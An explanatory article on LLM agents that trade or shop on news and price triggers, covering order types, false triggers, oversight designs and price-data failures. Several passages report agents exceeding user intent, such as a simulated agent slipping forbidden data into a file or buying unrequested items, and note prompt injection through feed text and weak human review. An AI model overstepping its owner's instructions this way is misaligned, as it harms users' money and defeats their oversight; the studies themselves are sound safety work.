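# Event-triggered AI agents: acting on news and price conditions without a human in the loop

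## What an event-triggered agent is and how it is built

An event-triggered agent is software that watches a feed and acts when a stated condition is met, without a further request from its owner. The feed can be headlines, social-media posts, prices or sensor readings, and the action can be selling shares, buying something from a shop or messaging a colleague. Simple versions, such as the thermostat and the instruction to a broker to sell at a set price, existed long before investors and brokers had computers. During 2026, several retail brokers and crypto exchanges let customers connect a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, to an account with real money in it. The owner can now state the condition in ordinary English, and the model can read the news, judge whether the condition holds and place the trade.

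Every event-triggered agent links an event, a condition and an action. The event is whatever the owner cares about in the world. The condition, also called the trigger, is the test the software can run on its feed. The two are never quite the same, because the software has access only to the feed. For example, a trading program meant to respond to an arrest receives text that reports one, and the text may be wrong, old or about somebody else. A trigger that fires when the event has not happened is called a false trigger.

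Suppose a $20,000 account holds 100 shares of a listed company at $100 each, 3,000 units of a crypto token at $2.00 each, and $4,000 in cash. The owner gives the agent standing instructions to sell all the shares if police arrest the company's chief executive, and all the tokens if their price falls below $1.60. The price condition is unambiguous, but the owner cares about $1.60 only as a sign that something has gone badly wrong with the token, much as a headline is a sign of the arrest.

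A human is in the loop if the owner must approve each sale before it happens. An owner who only watches, and can step in, is "on the loop". An owner who is asleep when the token's price falls is neither in the loop nor on it.

### From feed to record

The process from the event to the finished sale has six stages: feed, trigger test, decision, permission, execution and record. Errors can occur at any stage.

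An event-triggered agent first needs a data feed, and the two instructions need different ones. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the US retail brokerage, gives an early list of ten tools that a customer's agent can call. One returns real-time share prices, with the previous close, for up to 20 companies at a time. None of the ten supplies news, so an agent meant to sell on news of an arrest must get its headlines from a web search or a paid data service, whose quality the broker does not control.

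How often the agent checks its feed also matters. An LLM runs only when a program calls it, so the usual design checks the feed on a schedule. Suppose the agent checks the token's price once every morning, and overnight the price falls from $2.00 to $1.20. The condition was met at $1.60, but the agent sells near $1.20, a difference of about $1,200 on 3,000 tokens.

The next step is the trigger test, which checks whether the condition has been met. For the token, this means comparing two numbers. For the arrest, it means reading a text to determine whether it reports that police have just arrested this person. Once the trigger has fired, the next step is the decision about what to do. The owner of the $20,000 account decided in advance to sell everything, but many instructions leave the amount, the timing or even the direction of the trade to the model.

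Permission is the stage at which a check separate from the decision determines whether the action may go ahead. The check might be a cap on order size or a person pressing "approve". It works best when it sits outside the model. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that a connected agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, but can place trades only in one account opened for the purpose. The broker's own systems enforce this limit, so a confused model cannot bypass it.

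In the execution step, the agent places the order. The tools Robinhood lists include one that simulates an order and returns warnings, one that places it, and one that cancels it if it is still open. Once a buyer has taken the 100 shares, the agent can't cancel the sale.

The last component is the record. Robinhood puts every order in an activity log, and when it announced the service in May, it promised that support staff could compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did (Robinhood, 2026). An order history will show that 100 shares sold at $94 and when, but not which headline triggered the sale, so whoever builds the agent has to save the headline too. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that an agent's multistep reasoning is hard to audit afterwards, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).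 The agent also needs the record itself, because without it the next scheduled check would find the same headline and try to sell the shares again.

### Orders, liquidity and borrowed money

A market order is an instruction to buy or sell at once, at whatever prices are on offer. A limit order sets the worst price the owner will accept, and goes unfilled if nobody meets it. Suppose the token has dropped through $1.60, and buyers want 1,000 tokens at $1.59, another 1,000 at $1.55 and a last 1,000 at $1.45. A market order to sell all 3,000 brings in $4,590, or $1.53 each. A limit order at $1.55 sells 2,000 and leaves the owner holding 1,000 tokens in a falling market.

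Those gaps between buyers reflect the market's liquidity, which is how much one can buy or sell without moving the price much. In a liquid market, the same sale might move the price by a fraction of a cent. Liquidity tends to disappear when an event-triggered agent needs it, because the news that triggers its sale also scares away buyers.

A stop order lies dormant until the price reaches a set level and then becomes active, normally as a market order. So a stop at $1.60 fixes when the selling starts and guarantees nothing about the price. (A variant, the stop-limit order, turns into a limit order instead and may not sell at all.)

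Short sellers try to profit from a falling price by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back for less before returning them. An agent might short a stock on news of an arrest, in addition to selling any shares the account already owns. If it shorts 100 shares at $92, and the price returns to $100 because the report was false, the account is down $800. The potential loss is unlimited because the share price can keep rising.

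Margin is money or credit that a broker provides, secured by the assets in the account. A trader who puts in $10,000 and borrows another $10,000 can hold $20,000 of shares. If the shares fall by a third, they are worth $13,333, the debt is still $10,000, and the trader's own stake is $3,333, or 25% of the holdings. If 25% is the broker's minimum, the broker can sell the shares without asking after any further fall. This is called liquidation, and it is itself an event-triggered action whose trigger the account owner does not control. With more leverage, a much smaller fall can lead to liquidation. Robinhood plans to offer its US customers crypto futures with up to ten times leverage, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). At ten times leverage, a 10% fall produces a loss equal to the entire deposit.

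A token is a unit that a blockchain records, a blockchain being a ledger that many computers keep in common. Tokens trade day and night, weekends included. Settlement is the moment at which the asset and the money finally change hands. US shares settle one business day after the trade. A transfer on a blockchain usually settles within seconds or minutes, and as a rule no central office exists that could reverse it. (A trade inside an exchange such as Coinbase only moves balances on that company's own books.)

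### A fixed rule, a classifier and an LLM

The oldest and simplest of these agents is the fixed rule, and the standard example is a stop order. It compares the price with a set level, and its owner can know beforehand exactly what it will do. It has no information about why the price moved, so a real collapse, a single freak trade in a thin market and a faulty quote all trigger the same sale. It also cannot carry out the arrest instruction except by waiting for the share price to fall, and by then other people have already sold.

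Trading firms that wanted to act on the news itself turned to classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. The developer gathers many past headlines, marks each one as reporting an executive's arrest or not, and fits a model that gives any new headline a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then sells whenever the score passes, say, 0.9. Only the scoring is learned, and the rule for selling is as fixed as in a stop order. The classifier goes wrong on wording unlike its training examples, such as a headline about the arrest of a *former* chief executive or about protesters who demand an arrest. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 makes the program sell on more false alarms, while raising it to 0.97 makes it miss more real arrests. The score also measures only what a text is about, not whether it is true, so an invented report in flawless news-agency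 style may well score higher than a clumsily written true one.

An LLM agent reads free text and also chooses the action. It can take in a whole article, including the word "former", and it needs no labelled examples for each new kind of event. But it also has to interpret its instruction. The News International contrasts such agents with older robo-advisors, which ask a customer a few questions and then rebalance a fixed set of funds, and gives the example of an agent told to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. That instruction leaves open what counts as dramatic, which exposure to reduce, and by how much. In the $20,000 account, selling half the tokens ($3,000) would satisfy it, and so would selling everything except the cash ($16,000). According to the same article, FINRA's report raises the concern that agents act beyond what the user intended, and that general-purpose agents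 may lack the financial knowledge for complex tasks.

A second weakness, which stop orders do not share, is prompt injection. An LLM receives both its owner's instructions and its evidence as text, so a post or article in the feed can also contain instructions.

An LLM agent, however, can decline to act. Bloomberg's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) describes an agent run by Jake Nesler, a software engineer, during a surge in Nvidia's shares after the chipmaker's results. The agent considered buying but did not, whereas a fixed rule to buy on strong earnings would have bought. Its decision spared Nesler an estimated $10,000 loss that week. This was only one good decision in the agent's first week of trading, and a random choice would have been right half the time.

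The kinds can also be combined. Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, suggests that a customer have an agent study 30 days of hourly prices, work out when the token ether tends to be cheapest, and schedule a $20 purchase at that hour every day for two weeks. The model uses its judgment once, at the start, when the owner is there to check the result, and a simple timer then triggers each purchase. A similar division could work for the $20,000 account. Where the exchange offers stop orders, the account's token instruction doesn't need an LLM, and using one adds ways to fail with little benefit. Only the arrest instruction needs an LLM, to read the news.

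### What firms sold in 2026

Most of these services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI agent connect to outside services and act in them. The customer links an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to the brokerage account and types instructions to the assistant. Firms differ in whether a person approves each order.

Gemini (2026), a US crypto exchange unrelated to Google's model of the same name, was early to open its full trading interface to customers' agents, a change it announced in April. Its examples are all pure price triggers: sell bitcoin when it reaches $100,000, or buy when the gap between the best buying and selling prices narrows to 0.01%. The announcement mentions no step at which a person approves an order. *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes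 the launch as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported harm. Bitget (2026), another crypto exchange, was more explicit in a press release the same month, advertising that its agent, GetClaw, trades in an account of its own without manual intervention.

Coinbase for Agents followed in June. A customer can tell an agent to place orders if the market drops by 5%, 10% or 15%, and can have it work in a separate portfolio or in the main account. At launch, Coinbase did not mention any approval of individual orders, and it said limits on trade size and spending would come "soon". Releasing the agent before the limits is awkward, because a limit on trade size is the only protection that still works if every earlier one has failed.

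Robinhood has the largest launch and the most confusing rules on whether customers must approve trades. In May it let technically minded customers connect their own agents, at first for shares only. Those agents could preview an order for the customer, but Robinhood warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. One of its sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share every time the price falls 2% or more in a day. In late September it added a ready-made agent to its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that roughly 29 million customers were to get access that week, with a choice of models from OpenAI and Anthropic and a limit on how much the agent can trade at a time. Roberts describes final approval of trades as something users can opt for, but according to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power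 to work*, approvals are "turned on by default". The company's own page is the better authority on a default setting, but in both accounts customers can choose to let the agent trade without their approval.

Robinhood's "Loops" are standing tasks that check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or that run all night. Roberts presents them as part of the new service, but Robinhood still marks them as coming soon. Owners who want a Loop to trade while they sleep will have to let it trade without approving each trade.

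Roberts also names eToro and Public among the firms that let customers connect agents through MCP, but does not describe how orders are approved there. The News International reports that the German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to the major AI assistants, both for analysis and for initiating trades.

Shopping agents use the same mechanism with smaller stakes. Alongside its trading service, Robinhood launched a virtual credit card for agents. In one of its examples, a collector's agent buys a new sneaker in the right size whenever the price drops below $300. The customer sets a spending limit and can opt in to approving purchases by hand. A false trigger here means an unwanted pair of shoes, which the customer can often return. Some conditions depend on data that strangers write, such as the rating in another Robinhood example, a five-star dog toy for no more than $30.

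The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July. By late September, Roberts reports, over 150,000 customers had opened one, about double the July figure and about half of one percent of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. These figures count accounts opened, so they are weak evidence of how much money the accounts hold or whether agents are active in them.

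Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day. TradingPedia, a much smaller outlet, calls the same 30 million "tool queries", which would include every request for a price or a balance. TradingPedia's description seems more plausible, because 30 million spread over 150,000 accounts is 200 a day for each. That would be a very large number of trades, but it is about what one would expect from an agent that looks up prices every few minutes to see whether a condition has been met. Neither figure separates the agents that trade unattended from those that only answer their owners' questions.

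## Deciding which actions may run without a person

An owner who wants an agent to trade at three in the morning has to accept that it will sometimes trade on something false. Whether that is worth it depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the trigger is true when it fires, G the gain from acting at once instead of after a check, and L the loss from acting on a false trigger. Acting at once gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. It beats checking, on average, only if pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

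p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a report of the chief executive's arrest has already pushed the price of the 100 shares in the $20,000 account from $100 to $90 when the agent reads it. If the report is true, the price will slide to $86 while the owner checks, so selling at once saves $400. If it is false, the price will return to $100, and the sale will have cost $1,000. The agent should sell unattended only if the chance that the report is true exceeds 1,000/1,400, or about 71%. This threshold assumes that losing a dollar matters as much as gaining one, so an owner who cannot afford the loss should require a higher probability.

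L depends heavily on whether the owner can undo the action. Suppose a shopping agent can save $60 on a pair of sneakers by buying now, and returning an unwanted pair costs $15. The agent needs to be right only 20% of the time. An agent that pays a stranger $6,000 in tokens to catch a $100 discount needs to be right 98% of the time, because nobody can reverse the transfer. A sale of shares lies in between, since the owner can buy them back, but only at the market price at that time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, suggests stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. The formula supports this, because a large L pushes the threshold towards 100% for any given gain.

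### Rare events defeat good detectors

The probability p can be far lower than the detector's accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent reads 500 headlines a day on 250 trading days, or 125,000 a year, and exactly one of them reports a real arrest of the chief executive. The detector catches 95% of real reports and wrongly flags 0.1% of irrelevant or untrue headlines, which is its false-positive rate. On average, it therefore produces about 125 false firings a year and 0.95 true ones. When the trigger fires, the chance that the arrest has happened is 0.95/125.95, or about 0.75%.

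At that rate, a false firing comes every second trading day on average, so the agent will probably sell the shares within the first week. Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 headlines, leaves 1.25 false firings a year and raises p to 43%, still well below 71%. Reaching 71% would require a rate of no more than about one false firing in 330,000 headlines.

Discarding headlines that don't name the company prevents fewer false firings than the drop in volume suggests, because the headlines that fool a detector are mostly about the right company: the former chief executive, a rumour, an old case back in court. If only five of the 500 headlines name the company, the agent reads 1,250 relevant headlines a year, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% among them would again give 1.25 false firings. The actual rate will be higher than 0.1%, because the filter removes the negatives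 that were easy to classify. Requiring corroboration from a source that did not copy the first report helps more, because it addresses the misleading headlines that the filter keeps.

The calculation also wrongly treats headlines as independent. A real arrest produces dozens of reports, which makes it easier to detect, but a false rumour copied by many sites does too. An owner should therefore count events rather than headlines when estimating p. Any estimate will be rough for an event that has never happened to this company, so with a threshold of 71%, the owner should estimate p cautiously.

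### How quickly news loses its value

G depends on how far the price moves while a person checks. The fastest traders leave almost nothing for anyone else. A study of more than 89 billion after-hours quotes, described in UC San Diego's *Earnings news cause immediate stock price jumps sometimes moving whole market*, found that earnings reports can move share prices within milliseconds. LLM agents are far slower. Many published designs call a model several times and spend minutes on each decision, and Wang and Saxena (2026) argue in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the news has already lost some of its advantage by then.

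*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested whether a slower agent could still profit from news, using 2026 headlines that reported new facts about ten stocks. Prices moved within the first hour, and a trade placed an hour after the headline, or at the next market opening, earned no measurable return. Trading within minutes showed no gain either, but the minute-by-minute data covered only 58 trading days and one earnings season, too little to rule out a gain. The largest moves followed headlines published outside regular trading hours, when the owner is asleep or away, which is the best argument for leaving an agent unattended. But to benefit, the agent needs a live feed and permission to trade before the open and after the close, because checking headlines every morning is too late.

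Other research finds slower reactions. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* reports that recent studies using language models conclude that prices take up to a few days to respond to news, long enough for sophisticated investors to earn a small profit after trading costs. Even if this is right, it adds little to the case for unattended trading, because when a price drifts for two days, the owner has time to read the article before trading. For a retail agent, the valuable part of the move is therefore often either over before the agent can act or still available after the owner has checked. G is large only for moves that take longer than the agent needs and less time than the owner needs.

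A true report can also lead to a bad sale. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), 31.2% of shares that had dropped on bad news fell a further 10% within the next 20 trading days, but 47.0% regained at least half of the first day's fall. An agent that sells after the drop is betting that the price will keep falling. The agents in that study could not tell which falls had gone too far. One of them, built on Google's Gemini model, judged almost every fall an overreaction and bought the shares in 96% of cases, and no agent's selection beat buying all of the shares. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) found that markets tend to underreact to news with hard numbers about a company's business and overreact to softer stories. An arrest probably belongs with the softer stories, which is another reason to expect little from selling immediately.

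### When a limit order is enough

If the condition is a price, the owner may not need an agent. Gemini's example of selling bitcoin at $100,000 needs only a limit order, which waits at the exchange and leaves nothing to misread. Buying a share if it falls 2% below yesterday's close also needs only a limit order, with its price reset each morning.

Limit orders work this way only for selling high or buying low. With the token at $2.00, a limit order to sell at $1.60 would execute immediately at about $2.00, because that price is better than the limit. Selling after a fall requires a stop order or a program that watches the price.

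An agent that does place the order itself can still attach a price limit. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes a loss Citigroup made in May 2018 on an order without one. The bank's London business was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. The exchange rejected both as too large. Staff split the purchase in two and resent the first part, for two million shares, with no price limit, but did not notice in time that the sale had also failed. With no sale to offset it, the purchase drove up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. It then barred traders from sending orders without a price limit unless a senior desk head had approved them.

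### Whether a person would catch the error

The decision rule so far assumes that a check always works, but one failed at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, describes what happened. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value, creating an order worth $444 billion. Because a price feed was down, the one total the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked right.

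The order system then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. The PRA counts 65 of the 711 as "hard blocks", which no trader could dismiss, and these removed $248 billion from the order. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

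An algorithm was set to sell the shares in small pieces over the day, and automatic controls suspended many of the orders as they began to execute. Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader saw a position that made no sense on a separate risk screen and found the mistake. By the time the trader had cancelled everything, at 09:10, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European indices had dropped sharply, and the bank lost $48 million. The staff covering the desk that monitored such orders had received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. They were phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling.

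According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of the order would have prevented the whole incident, and Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The case is an imperfect analogy for an agent because the trader was confirming their own order and knew what it was meant to be. A person reviewing an agent's proposal doesn't start with that knowledge, but they also have no mistake of their own to defend.

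A person who reviews a machine's proposals may show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. An agent that has made a few good trades gains its owner's trust in the same way.

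Automation bias is not always so strong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did a task from their own jobs. An owner with $20,000 in the account has a stake but is seldom an expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Checking a report that police have arrested someone likewise takes much more work than pressing "approve".

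The most direct evidence comes from people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users approve without reading. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures in support of a product that replaces the human reviewer with an automatic one, and the testers had no project of their own to protect, so people guarding their own money may refuse more often. Those conditions were the same throughout a session, so they are less likely to explain the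 decline.

In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people did better. The 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke an instruction that the user had given at the start. Some requests looked innocent on their own, such as sending an approved person a file that the agent had quietly filled with forbidden data. The researchers varied how much the reviewer saw:

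| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

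Better information roughly halved the volunteers' errors and doubled the time they took. The last arrangement's advantage over the plain log is uncertain, because the margin of error includes no difference. Even the worst group refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had constant practice in refusing. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous request among many routine ones, which is also the situation of an owner whose agent is usually right.

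A false trigger may also be harder to spot than a dangerous command. An order to sell 100 shares can be exactly what the owner asked for, even though the headline that triggered it was wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people supervise a programming agent whose work sometimes had hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects but felt highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. An owner who checks only the ticker and the number of shares before approving an order makes the same mistake.

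If the reviewer stops only a share c of false triggers, asking saves an average of cL on each one, and the decision rule becomes to act without asking when p exceeds cL/(G + cL). With G = $400 and L = $1,000, the threshold is 71% for a reviewer who stops every false trigger and 65% for one as good as the best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment (c = 0.76). It falls to 53% with the ordinary prompt (c = 0.45) and 25% with Anthropic's testers (c = 0.136).

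When the detector whose firings are true 43% of the time sells unattended, it costs an average of $395 more per firing than it would with a perfect check. Sending each sale to an inattentive approver costs an average of $491 more than a perfect check, because the approver lets most of the false sales through and delays all the true ones. The lower cost of selling unattended doesn't justify a bad trigger, and an owner in that position should improve the trigger or the check before choosing between the two options.

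### What each form of oversight costs

*Approval of each action* is the most familiar design. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested it with people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach and spent 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action. For another group, a model reviewed each action first and referred only the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven that went too far, but participants approved 46% of them.

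A check that takes eight seconds, or even the 33 seconds of Hossain and colleagues' best design, is acceptable for a trade that happens twice a year. Most of the delay comes from the owner's absence. If a request arrives at midnight and the owner wakes at seven, the check takes seven hours and the advantage of acting quickly is lost. If an agent makes dozens of requests a day, the owner's attention becomes scarcer than time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the approval process had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched the requests off, and in 31 the request had shown a command without making its effect clear. A useful request to sell on news of an arrest would show the headline, its publisher and publication time, the owner's original instruction, and the lowest price the agent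 will accept.

With *approval above a size*, the owner reviews only the largest trades, which could do the most damage. The agent might buy $100 of shares without asking but need permission to sell $10,000 worth. This saves almost all the time approval would take for small trades but none for large ones. However, the agent could make thirty $100 purchases, totaling $3,000, without any approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) finds that a size threshold also needs a limit on the running total, since approval protects only against the actions it covers.

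Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people examine requests more carefully when they see fewer of them. A third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. These participants saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the overreach that reached them, against 40% among those who were asked about every action. Yan did not test why, but participants who had written rules may have assumed that any request they still saw complied with them. The comparison is imperfect because those who had chosen "never" no longer saw the requests they would have refused, and Yan recruited some of this group separately. But even counting the automatic refusals, the group blocked only 40% of the overreach.

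Under *delay with a veto*, the agent announces the sale, waits, and goes ahead unless the owner objects. The owner needs to act only if something looks wrong. But when the trigger is true, any fall in price during the wait adds to the loss, and an owner who is asleep can't object. Suppose the owner sees half of the notices in time and stops 45% of the false sales among them. The delay then prevents 22.5% of false sales. For the detector that is right 43% of the time, this saves about $128 per firing, so the wait pays only if it costs less than roughly $300 of the $400 that selling immediately was worth on a true trigger. That could be true of a short wait but not of a whole night. The delay also allows time for a correction to arrive before the sale.

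Citigroup's trader had a veto of this kind by accident, because the algorithm was selling slowly. Selling in pieces is a sensible way to build one in deliberately. For example, the agent could sell ten shares immediately and the remaining 90 over the next half hour, so the owner can stop it partway. Citigroup's trader stopped the algorithm after looking at a screen that showed the actual position instead of the order, while the people whose job was to watch did not intervene.

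*A signed advance mandate* moves approval to when the owner writes the instruction. People seem to engage more with plans than with single steps. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, though they presumably reject many of those plans because they prefer a different one, not because they found a danger.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, turns the advance approval into something a shop can verify. When Google launched it with some 60 other organisations, VentureBeat gave the example of an agent that buys an item once it reaches a certain low price, without the user being there. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, distinguishes two modes. In the "human present" mode, the user sees the final basket and approves it. In the "human not present" mode, the process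 has these steps:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate, a list of constraints that the purchase must satisfy, together with a cryptographic key that identifies the agent.
2. The user reads and approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no LLM involved.
3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, the shop signs the exact contents of the basket. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that basket with its own key, and presents both mandates.
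4. The shop and the company that supplies the payment credentials check, again in ordinary code, that the purchase meets every constraint. If it doesn't, they refuse it.

The agent may present another purchase under the same mandate only if the first has been rejected, which prevents it from buying the shoes twice. The signed mandates and receipts also give both sides evidence in a dispute.

*Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, a guide from the European payments company Worldline, gives the example of telling an agent to buy a limited-edition pair of sneakers when they go on sale next Tuesday, if the price is under €250. The price condition is as safe as a limit order, because the shop signs the price the customer will pay and the payment system compares it with the limit. If the agent misreads the price, the purchase fails.

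No such check exists for the arrest. A mandate could prove that the owner had authorised the sale of 100 shares on news of an arrest, and the broker could verify the number of shares and the lowest acceptable price. But only the agent would have judged whether the arrest took place, so a false headline would lead to a sale that still counted as authorised. AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. This works for a sneaker release next Tuesday, but an instruction about an arrest that may never happen has no natural end date. Its owner must either sign it again every few weeks or leave a broad permission open for years.

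Writing rules in advance takes little time. In Yan's experiment, participants who did so spent 129 seconds in total, including the setup, while those who approved every action spent 142 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved would grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once. Getting people to commit to a decision in advance was harder. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. The 16 rules set to "never" blocked every action they covered.

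AP2 has little practical track record so far. At the end of July, Lumar (2026), a company that assesses how ready websites are for agents, listed only early pilots, with no verified production deployment by a third party. AP2 also covers payments, not share trading, so the owner of the $20,000 account would have to rely on whatever limits the broker enforces.

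## Defining a price condition that fires only when meant

The instruction "sell if the price falls below $100" leaves out most of the details a program needs, even though a price looks like a much easier condition to define than an arrest. It doesn't specify which price the owner means, how recent that price has to be, whether a single trade at $99.98 counts, or whether the agent should sell if the price was already $95 when it started watching. If the owner doesn't specify these details, the software will use its default settings.

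### Which price

The last trade is the price of the most recent completed deal, and most apps display it as "the price". It can mislead if that deal was unusual or happened long ago. The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, and the ask is the lowest any seller will accept. The bid matters most to an owner who wants to sell, because it is what a sale would bring. But the best bid may cover only part of the sale, and in a thin market it can drop for a few seconds because one buyer has withdrawn. The midpoint is halfway between the bid and the ask. When the two are far apart, nobody may be willing to trade near it.

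Crypto exchanges also publish an index price, which combines prices from several exchanges. A freak trade on one exchange barely moves the index, but the price on the exchange where the owner has to sell may be well below it. The mark price is an exchange's own estimate of what a leveraged position is worth, usually based on the index price. Owners who have borrowed money need to watch the mark price because the exchange uses it to decide when to liquidate them, but there may be no offer to trade at that price.

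A time-weighted average price weights each price by how long it lasted. If a token at $2.00 trades at $1.21 for ten seconds, its 30-minute average falls by less than half a cent. But if the token drops from $2.00 to $1.20 and stays there, the average takes 15 minutes to reach $1.60.

Someone who uses a broker's stop order may not get to choose which type of price triggers it. The SEC, the US securities regulator, warns that some firms activate stop orders on the last sale price and others on quotations, so the same stop can fire at one broker and not at another.

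### Wrong prices without an attacker

Exchanges and data systems produce false prices even when nobody is trying to manipulate the market. On 3 June 2024, during a technical fault at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares fell from about $622,000 to about $185 within seconds. The Stack (2024) reported that the organisation that distributes NYSE's prices said a new software release might have caused faulty price limits that morning. NYSE halted trading but did not cancel the mistaken trades until nearly 4 p.m. Galik (2024), chief executive of the broker Interactive Brokers, told the SEC in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* that $185 therefore remained the displayed last price until trading resumed at 11:35.

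During the halt, some Interactive Brokers customers placed market orders to buy Berkshire, apparently expecting to pay about $185. Trading resumed at $648,000, and within 98 seconds the price climbed to $741,971, where some of the customers bought. The broker took over many of these trades as a favour to its customers and reported a loss of about $48 million (Interactive Brokers, 2024). An agent told to buy Berkshire below $500,000 could have made the same mistake by placing a market order. A limit order at $500,000 would have gone unfilled.

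The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the US stock market to fluctuate over the next month, rose 180% to almost 66 before the market opened on 5 August 2024 and finished the day around 39. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), traces much of this misleading jump to the index's use of the midpoints of quotes for options, which are contracts that pay off if the market moves past a set level. An option with a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15 has a midpoint of 10. If nervous dealers raise the bid to 10 cents and the ask to 30, the midpoint doubles to 20 cents without a trade. Early that morning, the gap between bid and ask exceeded 80% of the midpoint for some options, compared with about 25% on other days.

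According to Bloomberg (2024), Cboe, which owns the VIX, acknowledged that thin trading had played a role in the surge but said investors' fear of contagion justified it. Both explanations are partly right. The VIX ended the day far above its starting point of about 23, so investors were more worried. But futures contracts on the index rose by only about 5 points while the index itself climbed 42 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), which suggests that most of the spike was an artefact of thin trading. An agent told to sell shares when the VIX passes 50 would have sold on a number that lasted a few hours at most. Requiring a similar rise in the futures would probably have prevented the sale.

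Programs on a blockchain usually get prices from a service called a price oracle. On 15 February 2026, an oracle used by the lending service Moonwell reported the wrong price for cbETH, a token that represents ether on deposit. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200, but the oracle left out the conversion from ether to dollars and reported a price of $1.12. According to Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026), bots that watch for loans with too little collateral repaid small debts and took large amounts of cbETH in exchange. These bots are also event-triggered agents, and their owners profited from the error. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of loans that the remaining collateral did not cover.

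Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million to a mispriced asset in November 2025, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. An AI tool had written at least part of the faulty code, according to the same entry.

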